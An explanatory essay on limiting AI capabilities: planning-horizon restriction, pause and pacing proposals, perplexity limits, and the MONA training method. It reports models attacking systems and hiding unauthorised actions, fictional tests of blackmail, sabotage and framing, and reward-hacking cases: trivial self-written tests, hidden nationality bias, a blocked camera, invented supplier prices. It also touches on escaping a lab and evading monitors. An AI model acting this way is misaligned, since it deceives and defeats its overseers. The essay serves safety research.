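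Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These incidents make it harder to assume that a model will respect a limit just because someone has told it to. They are weaker evidence for the Arbital argument, which depends on a system breaking rules in order to become more capable.

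One reply is that a missing ability is harder to get around than a block, because the system has to acquire the ability first. Commenters on *Superintelligence 13* argued about how much this helps. One proposed an AI that never sees program code, with a filter that deletes any code-like structure the AI invents. The commenter estimated that this AI would need several weeks to learn to hack if it got onto the internet. Another replied that analysing structure is probably integral to general intelligence, so the AI might build something cleverer than itself in its own memory without touching its code. A delay of several weeks is nearly useless unless somebody is watching the system.

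Another reply is that some restrictions weaken the incentive itself. Suppose an upgrade takes 20 days, during which the system earns nothing, and then doubles its daily earnings. The upgrade pays off only if the system plans more than 40 days ahead. A system with a ten-day horizon would have no reason to defeat a block on upgrading, although it might still pay for quick help with a delivery schedule.

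Arbital's argument shows that a block on a capable goal-seeking system is unreliable unless somebody also works on the system's goals, and that the block becomes less reliable as the system becomes more capable. This is not an argument against limits, since it begins with developers wanting one. The unreliability is a serious weakness in a plan for superintelligence, but it matters much less for a system that does not pursue goals across many steps or lacks the skill to get around the block.

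### Safety research needs capable systems

Some failures appear only once a system is capable enough to produce them. If Anthropic had never given Claude tools, it might still not know that its chat-based safety training left a gap. Critics conclude that restriction delays the discovery of both problems and solutions, so developers would reach the dangerous systems later but no better prepared.

Lindsey's account of recent models gives some support to the view that restriction only postpones the problem. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly because of these changes, Lindsey's team now puts more effort into methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. With weaker models, researchers would have had less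 reason to hurry. But the same changes are also a reason to do the research before models get stronger, because a model that reasons without writing is harder to study.

Researchers can also learn a good deal from small models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and tried to improve its scores on public safety tests. The best methods significantly reduced the problems and also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

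So some fixes found on a small model also work on a larger one, which weakens the claim that safety research must wait for the most capable systems. But the agents that found the fixes ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a general model that can plan and run experiments, so the study also shows how a capable system can speed up safety research. All ten problems also had tests already, and researchers can write a test for a failure that no model has yet shown only if they predict it.

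A developer could restrict the systems it sells while studying unrestricted versions in its laboratory. This would protect customers and let most of the research continue, but the dangerous system would still exist, and somebody could steal it. The laboratory would also fail to contain the long-term planning systems that Cohen and colleagues want to ban if those systems could persuade someone to release them or hack their way out.

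Whether restriction leaves developers better prepared depends on how much it delays dangerous abilities and how much it slows safety research. Suppose developers would otherwise add a dangerous ability in four years, and learning to control it takes six years at the present pace of research. If a restriction holds the ability back until year eight, researchers have enough time as long as they keep at least three-quarters of their present pace. At half that pace, they would need twelve years, and the ability would still arrive too soon. The critics would have to show that restriction slows safety research about as much as it delays the danger, and the blackmail case shows only that it would slow the research somewhat.

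### Working on what systems want

People who make these objections mostly prefer to work on motivation selection. The encyclopedia entry *Motivation selection method* lists four kinds, including domesticity. The other three are direct specification, which means writing down rules or goals for the AI; indirect normativity, which gives it a procedure for working out what it ought to value; and augmentation, which starts with a system that already has good motives and makes it more capable.

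In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) describes a more recent approach. He calls an input dangerous if the AI really could get away with going rogue on it, and safe otherwise. Developers first make sure that the AI follows instructions on safe inputs, and then need its good behaviour to continue on dangerous ones. They can't simply test this, because the first failed test might be the catastrophe. The approach does not rule out limits, since Carlsmith also plans to cover ways of controlling an AI's options.

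Everything then depends on whether alignment training carries over to situations unlike those in training. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on a small scale, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4. They gave copies of the model different kinds of extra training, then compared how often each copy misbehaved in three fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic had trained the underlying model before publishing the scenarios, so its training data could not have included descriptions of them. The researchers measured the extra training text in tokens, pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word.

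| Extra training | Amount of text | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

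The advice data is the most interesting because it least resembles the test. In the test the AI faces a temptation and has to act, while in the advice data a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Claude wrote this data by drafting an answer, then revising it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the revision, misbehaviour rose to 19%, so examples of giving advice were not enough without good reasoning behind them.

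Training on close copies of the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits, whereas the advice data gave the best overall result on an audit of that kind. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such copies, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

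Seven months later, Lindsey was less hopeful. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some of Kutasov and colleagues' results fit this. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on the name. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when researchers asked what it believed than when they asked what Claude believed.

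The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carries over and Lindsey argues that much of it does not. Nobody yet knows how to tell in advance which training will carry over to a situation that is too dangerous to test. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards, and they have no systematic evidence on how well the methods work as models grow. Even if alignment is the only lasting solution, it is therefore not yet reliable enough to make restriction unnecessary.

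Kutasov and colleagues also note that models are not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic. Developers could let Claude fail, work out why, and try again. That method works only while the systems are too limited to do irreparable harm.

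## The case that postponement is worth having

Some people accept that limits on AI will eventually end but still defend them, because a delay gives time to prepare. Researchers can use it to work on alignment and better tests, governments can build institutions able to regulate AI, and societies can strengthen their defences against engineered viruses and cyberattacks. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much the danger falls in the meantime and what is lost by waiting.

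Most of this debate concerns development restraint, which holds back stronger systems of every kind. Leaving one ability out of a system can also delay risks, usually with less loss of benefits. If developers leave hacking out of the purchasing system for two years, the company still gets its parts. A worldwide halt on stronger systems might delay new medicines, but it would also stop a reckless rival.

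### What the time is for

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, starts from the point that safety research takes time. If at any stage developers don't have enough time to make sure that the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity, they will fail. He thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this point. Someone who admits that humanity might survive only by slowing down, but still rules it out, is in effect planning to die if slowing down proves necessary.

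He would prefer that developers stop at each new level of capability until they can show that the next step is safe enough, rather than take one long pause while researchers solve alignment for good. Above all, he wants the option of stopping if the evidence gets worse, which he calls "building the brakes".

Carlsmith would spend most of the time gained on alignment research. AI systems would do much of it, because human researchers are few and slow, so any rule that slows development must leave researchers enough computing power and models capable enough to help. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make people more intelligent, since they doubt that today's researchers can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects that biological enhancement would require a delay of more than a decade to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and let them do the alignment research. Copying a human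 brain into a computer would produce faster researchers, but he thinks the technology is a long way off without much help from AI.

Carlsmith treats limited systems as a temporary step toward safe superintelligence. Narrow, less independent or more short-sighted systems might provide many of the benefits people want, though he suspects people would give up more than Aguirre hopes. He doesn't think the world could rely on such systems forever, because somebody would have to enforce the limits permanently, and never getting the benefits they can't provide could itself be a catastrophe.

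### Whether rivals would slow down too

Carlsmith thinks the incentives in the AI race may be less bleak than the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country rushes and gets there first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes.

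If one country is rushing, the other does better to rush too, because a 50% risk of extinction is better than a 60% risk and it would prefer to end up in charge itself. But if one country is waiting, the other raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50% by rushing, and winning is probably not worth that. So each country wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A credible promise to wait can be enough to make waiting the best choice for both.

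The example assumes that both governments believe in the danger. A government that doesn't will rush whatever the other does and won't want an agreement, which makes the situation worse than a prisoner's dilemma.

A single developer can also slow down without waiting for anyone else. If it is ahead, it can use its lead to work on safety, but the time it gains is limited to the length of that lead. A developer without a lead falls behind its competitors when it slows down.

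### When delay is a mistake

Each year without safe superintelligence, people die of diseases it might have cured, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might end civilisation. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks this is easy to achieve for a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

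Delay therefore becomes a mistake once safety research slows enough, even if some danger from AI remains. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety, or who would pause over a 1% risk without asking how fast it is falling. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, Bostrom considers only people alive today and finds that they should accept a delay of a few years at most, even if the initial risk is 99%. Carlsmith arrives at a longer delay partly because he gives weight to future generations.

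He worries most that enforcing a delay would concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can approve a company's next model without building any models itself, much as aviation regulators certify aircraft. No neutral body exists to do this between hostile countries. To judge whether an American model was safe, international inspectors might need to see America's most valuable technical secrets, and the American government would assume that any Chinese inspector would pass them to China. The countries could instead merge their projects, or one country could become powerful enough to impose the rules on everyone else, but either would give very few people a great deal of power.

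A delay could also let authoritarian countries catch up with democratic ones, and Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI safety are often reluctant to admit this. A badly designed delay might provoke a backlash or leave an overhang that society is unprepared for. He still supports serious efforts at restraint, but he would give up a particular scheme if these drawbacks outweighed the reduction in risk.

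A delay would also be hard to sustain for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developers stopped, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up after a little over three halvings, or just over two years. A project with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since fewer people could run large experiments, although AI researchers might speed it up again. He concludes that a few years of delay are realistic but decades probably aren't, and that the first few years would be the most valuable for alignment.

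### Three designs

The longest delay comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The United States and China form a coalition and bring in as many other countries as they can.
2. The coalition bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
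3. Intelligence agencies and police locate the world's AI chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility.
4. Governments forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.
5. The coalition puts pressure on countries that refuse, for example through sanctions, and disrupts their projects if it has to.

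People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times the permitted amount of training compute. The research ban is meant to stop better algorithms from making models trained below the threshold more and more capable.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until superintelligence can be developed safely, potentially for decades. Developers have yet to solve much easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers. Scher and colleagues think the hardest problems are likely to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. By that reasoning, a five-year halt might well be too short, because it would end whether or not anyone had solved alignment.

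They also say the agreement has to cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They concede that their plan would give up some useful AI, the American lead and some sensitive information, that it would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

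Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". His main concern in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones. He thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. He therefore proposes that companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially. Companies would also have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

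Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and believes careful developers can build it safely.

Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version of the wait. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly short. He calculates that if humans lose control after six more generations of Claude, six 14-day waits would give humanity an extra 84 days. Even waits of 60 to 90 days would add only 360 to 540 days by the same method. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

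His calculation leaves out one benefit. Anthropic's rule forbids using the new model for capabilities research but allows its use in safety research, so for 14 days safety researchers have a better assistant than the people building the next model. Two weeks of that probably doesn't make much difference. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic also voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft.

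OpenAI's proposed limits on AI capability have no fixed timetable. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing a limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

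Altman and Brockman measure AI against people because they think alignment may not be enough. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that even a perfectly aligned AI that is "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If they are right, some limits should remain after researchers solve alignment, and delay does more than give researchers time for that work.

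| Design | What developers may not do | When the limit ends or rises | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Train above 10²⁴ operations or do research towards superintelligence | When superintelligence can be developed safely, potentially after decades | Coalition inspectors and national intelligence agencies |
| Amodei | Use a much stronger new model to improve later ones | After perhaps 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends the wait | Outside testers, resident evaluators and a government agency |
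| OpenAI | Pass an agreed level of ability relative to people | When developers show adequate safeguards for the next level | Not specified |

Amodei's wait is the easiest to apply because its length is fixed at 90 days, but it ends unless the agency steps in, even if the tests have produced no reassuring results. OpenAI's design is closest to the repeated approvals that Carlsmith favours. But Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

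### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on how capable AI may become needs a measure of capability. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed a week earlier. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to guess the next token from the ones before. If a text has N tokens, and the model gives the i-th token a probability of p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) before seeing it, then

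L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), and perplexity = e^L.

L is the loss, also known as log-perplexity. Lower is better.

Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.69 and 1.39, so the loss is their average, 0.92, and the perplexity is about 2.5. A better model gives each token a probability of 1/2. Its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, so it is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

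This small improvement is about as large as the one Pachocki is concerned about. He reports a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's main test, and says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70.

Pachocki chose perplexity because he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data, and that other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. He also warns that AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than researchers can improve monitoring. Developers should therefore agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until monitoring reaches a specific milestone.

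A limit on perplexity still works when training algorithms improve, unlike the computing thresholds in the draft treaty. If a new algorithm makes training twice as efficient, the same number of operations produces a better model. The model's perplexity falls to reflect the improvement, but the operation count stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a similar point from a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He also quotes Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Without such predictions, developers can't tell whether the next dangerous ability will arrive at 0.72 or has already arrived.

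Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's own figures and three objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. He compares OpenAI's models on loss and on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally:

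| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses, so a limit on loss would not have distinguished between them.

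Kaplan also objects that developers can change the number by adjusting how they train the model or format the test. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast each company's loss falls, but not a loss of 0.8 at one company with the same loss at another.

His most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Cohen and colleagues would have particular reason to agree, since the long-term planning agents they want to ban are mainly produced by reinforcement learning. A badly chosen limit could therefore hold back a model's general knowledge while encouraging developers to train it harder to pursue rewards.

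In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast capability would still rise under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds at the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, which would delay dangerous abilities but not prevent them.

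Kaplan still considers loss useful and wants to use it alongside measures of general capability, of how well a model can evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on the ability to evade monitoring would be closer to capability restriction than a limit on perplexity, because it targets a dangerous ability and still allows a model to improve at biology.

### Doubts about who sets the pace, and whether it matters

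David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford audits more easily than a new competitor. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

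Some details of the plan don't fit the charge well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) approvingly quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from being sued. The proposed wait would also restrict the companies with the strongest models most. Even if Sacks is right about Amodei's plan, the charge is an objection to letting companies write the rules and has little force against a delay that governments design and enforce.

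Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree more deeply with the supporters of delay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how soon AI affects the world will depend more on people and organisations, which change slowly, than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They favour reforming institutions and consider societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

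If they are right, slowing the best models would achieve less than its supporters hope, because society already has some time to adapt and mostly needs to use it. Carlsmith would also use the time to prepare society, but they disagree with him about what happens if nobody slows down. Better hospitals and more secure power grids take years to build, which is soon enough if organisations adopt AI gradually, but too late if AI systems improve themselves within months and act without waiting for anyone to adopt them.

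Those who think restriction makes AI safe enough, those who think it only postpones the problem and those who value the postponement disagree mainly about four things: whether limits on planning, reasoning or knowledge actually reduce harmful behaviour, whether developers can leave out the dangerous abilities and keep the useful ones, how long limits last before someone removes them or a system works around them, and whether the extra time makes the world any safer. Someone who expects limits to last two years has to explain what will change in that time, which is hardly necessary for someone who expects them to work, sacrifice little usefulness and last for decades.

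## Limiting how far ahead a system plans

In theory, a system's planning horizon is one of the easier things to limit, because in reinforcement learning a single number can set it. Developers reward the system for what it does, and the number they choose determines how much a later reward counts in favour of the actions that led to it.

### Discounting

Training divides the work into steps. In each step, the system takes one action, such as sending an email, and receives a response. If rₖ is the reward that arrives k steps from now, ordinary training tries to maximise

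G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, a reward counts in full however late it arrives. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

Suppose a plan loses 1 point now and gains 100 points after 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gain is worth 100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 points, so training favours the plan. With a factor of 0.9, the gain is worth about 0.5 points, less than the initial loss, so training discourages the plan. The plan stops being worthwhile when the factor falls below about 0.91.

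Discounting shrinks distant rewards but never removes them. If the same plan earned 200 points, it would be just worth taking even at a discount factor of 0.9. Developers can prevent this by capping the reward for each step. If the cap is 1 point, everything the system could earn from step 50 onwards is worth at most about 0.05 points at a factor of 0.9, compared with about 60 points at 0.99. Developers can also use a hard cut-off, which counts the rewards from the next few steps in full and ignores all later ones, however large.

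Both methods measure the horizon in steps rather than time. A purchasing system might take 50 steps in an afternoon if each step is one email, but need nearly a year if each step is a week's orders. A short horizon therefore restricts a system only if each step is small.

Developers of language-model agents have used discounting mostly to make the agents work faster. *GEM*, a set of training environments for such agents, includes a game in which a model guesses a number from 1 to 50 and learns after each guess whether to go higher or lower. *GEM* (2025) reports that lower discount factors pushed a small model towards the best strategy, halving the range each time, which takes about 5.6 guesses.

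Discounting can reduce performance on harder tasks. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs that involve several apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm and switching off all the others. They compared their own method, which has no discounting, with an existing method that used the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.95, at which a reward 40 steps away keeps only about 13% of its value. The smallest model completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks with the new method and 64.5% with the older one. For the largest model, the figures were 78.7% and 57.0%. The two methods differ in other ways, but Ma and colleagues also varied the discounting within their own method. With discounting, all three sizes of model did worse, and the agents finished sooner but failed more of the hard tasks.

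### Training horizon, task length and goals

A system's training horizon can differ from the length of the tasks people give it and from how far ahead its own goals extend. Suppose developers train the purchasing system on simulated weeks, and a company then runs it for a year. In training, the system might have learned to care about each week's accounts, or about the company's profits with no end date. Either goal could earn the same reward during a simulated week, so the training scores would not show which one the system had.

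Systems can take on longer tasks without being trained over a longer horizon. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, points out that the number of steps in a task also doesn't depend on how much text a model can process at once, since software can summarise the earlier work for it. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent for very long tasks that first learned from pieces of long runs and then practised under gradually longer time limits. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, found that models trained to answer reasoning problems in one turn also did well over several turns, provided the problem contained all the necessary information.

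Developers have a practical reason to begin training with short tasks. If each of 50 steps has a 90% chance of going right, the whole task succeeds about once in 200 attempts, and a system rewarded only for complete success gets very little to learn from. *h1* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of such tasks, that starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them requires exponentially fewer attempts than starting at full length. This makes long-horizon training more efficient, so it helps developers extend how far ahead a system plans rather than limit it.

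If skills learned with a short training horizon carry over to long tasks, the short horizon reduces a system's usefulness less than it first appears to. But unwanted goals could carry over in the same way.

### How MONA works

The best-developed proposal for a short training horizon is MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, and describe it in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper. Reward hacking means earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. It is multi-step when the agent needs at least two actions to get the undeserved reward.

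Training works as follows:

1. The agent takes one action.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI, judges how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. The agent receives this approval plus any immediate reward.
4. Training uses that total to make the action more or less likely in future. Rewards from later steps have no effect on it.

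In state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action aᵢ with the highest expected value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

up to the end of the task. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval.

MONA differs from simply giving a system a short horizon. In the purchasing company's case, a system with a one-month horizon never tests the cheaper supplier's parts, because the savings come too late. Under MONA, a manager who expects the company to need these parts for years can approve of the test, and the system learns to propose it. But the system doesn't learn a plan whose benefit the manager can't see, even if that plan would make more money.

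In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the manager's contribution "foresight-via-reward" and the ordinary kind of foresight "foresight-via-optimization". They prefer the manager's kind because a person has predicted that the rewarded actions will be useful, whereas with the ordinary kind, training can discover strategies that nobody understands.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, its immediate reward and the approval it is about to receive, but not any later state or reward. So it has a reason to mislead the overseer now, but not to prepare a later deception. They also prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly measures how well the expert would do after each action. The agent isn't limited to imitating people, because it can choose a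 better action than the expert would have chosen.

### The three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each, both agents received the same feedback, and the only difference was whether later rewards could affect earlier actions.

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems by writing ten tests for the program, then the program itself. An AI judge scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. The researchers ran each method ten times, with 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

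After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent was cheating. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. It earned a high training score, but its programs did badly on tests it had not written. The MONA agent earned a lower training score, but its programs did better on those tests. Its reward for writing tests never depended on the program, so it gained nothing by making them easy.

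The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They think this affected its learning in subtle ways, which makes the result a little harder to apply to normal training.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

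A monitor penalised summaries that referred to nationality. Both agents learned to avoid the penalty, which averaged less than 0.002 out of a possible 1. But over five runs the ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, while the MONA agent scored about 0.4. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, and the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the finances of applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone, and to take that tone into account when it made the decision.

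The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a simulated four-by-four grid. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move. The designers want it to push in one box. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Even if this takes 20 extra moves, the agent loses only 0.2 points and gains 1 for the second box. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games, while the MONA agent never cheated and did what the designers wanted in 99.9% of games.

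Because the grid is simple, the researchers could try horizons between one step and the whole game. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When they made the overseer's judgements less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, though some horizons still gave good performance without cheating. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could safely have a longer horizon. In real tasks, however, developers won't know how many steps the easiest way of cheating takes.

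A fourth setting gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but did not settle into it, so the experiment could not show whether MONA would prevent it.

### What MONA leaves open

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, an agent sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers' penalty for long programs happened to remove the incentive to do this. Flattery and many lies also take only one step. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with simulated suppliers, and each one could fit in a single email. Training it with MONA would have discouraged this only if the overseer disapproved of the email.

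Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step cheating is usually easier to detect and less harmful, as long as developers keep the steps small. They offer no guarantee even against multi-step cheating, because a series of actions that each look good might still lead to a bad result. An agent might also have goals that differ from its reward, and choose an action now that commits it to pursuing those goals later. Training would not encourage this or necessarily prevent it.

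The Camera Dropbox result also depended on an unusually good overseer. The researchers first computed how an agent should play if its goal was to push in only one box, then used that solution, which real overseers don't have in advance, to calculate the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this overseer with a learned one. One statistical model predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to lead to cheating, and the difference between the predictions was used as the approval.

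| Training | Cheating | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA, ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released. In the third row, the agent still never cheated but usually failed at the task.

Heath calls this a pilot and interprets it cautiously. An agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, and this agent had less than a six-hundredth of the training. Most configurations ran only once. The pilot shows that the software works and that a poor overseer can make an agent useless without making it cheat. It can't show whether longer training would make the agent competent, teach it to cheat, or both. Even the comparison with ordinary training is uncertain, since an ordinary agent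 might not have learned to block the camera in 1,536 steps either.

### Why the overseer must not look at the results

An obvious way to improve the overseer would be to let it see how each action turned out. Suppose that it waits until the task ends, adds up the later rewards and uses the total as its approval:

rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ) = γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

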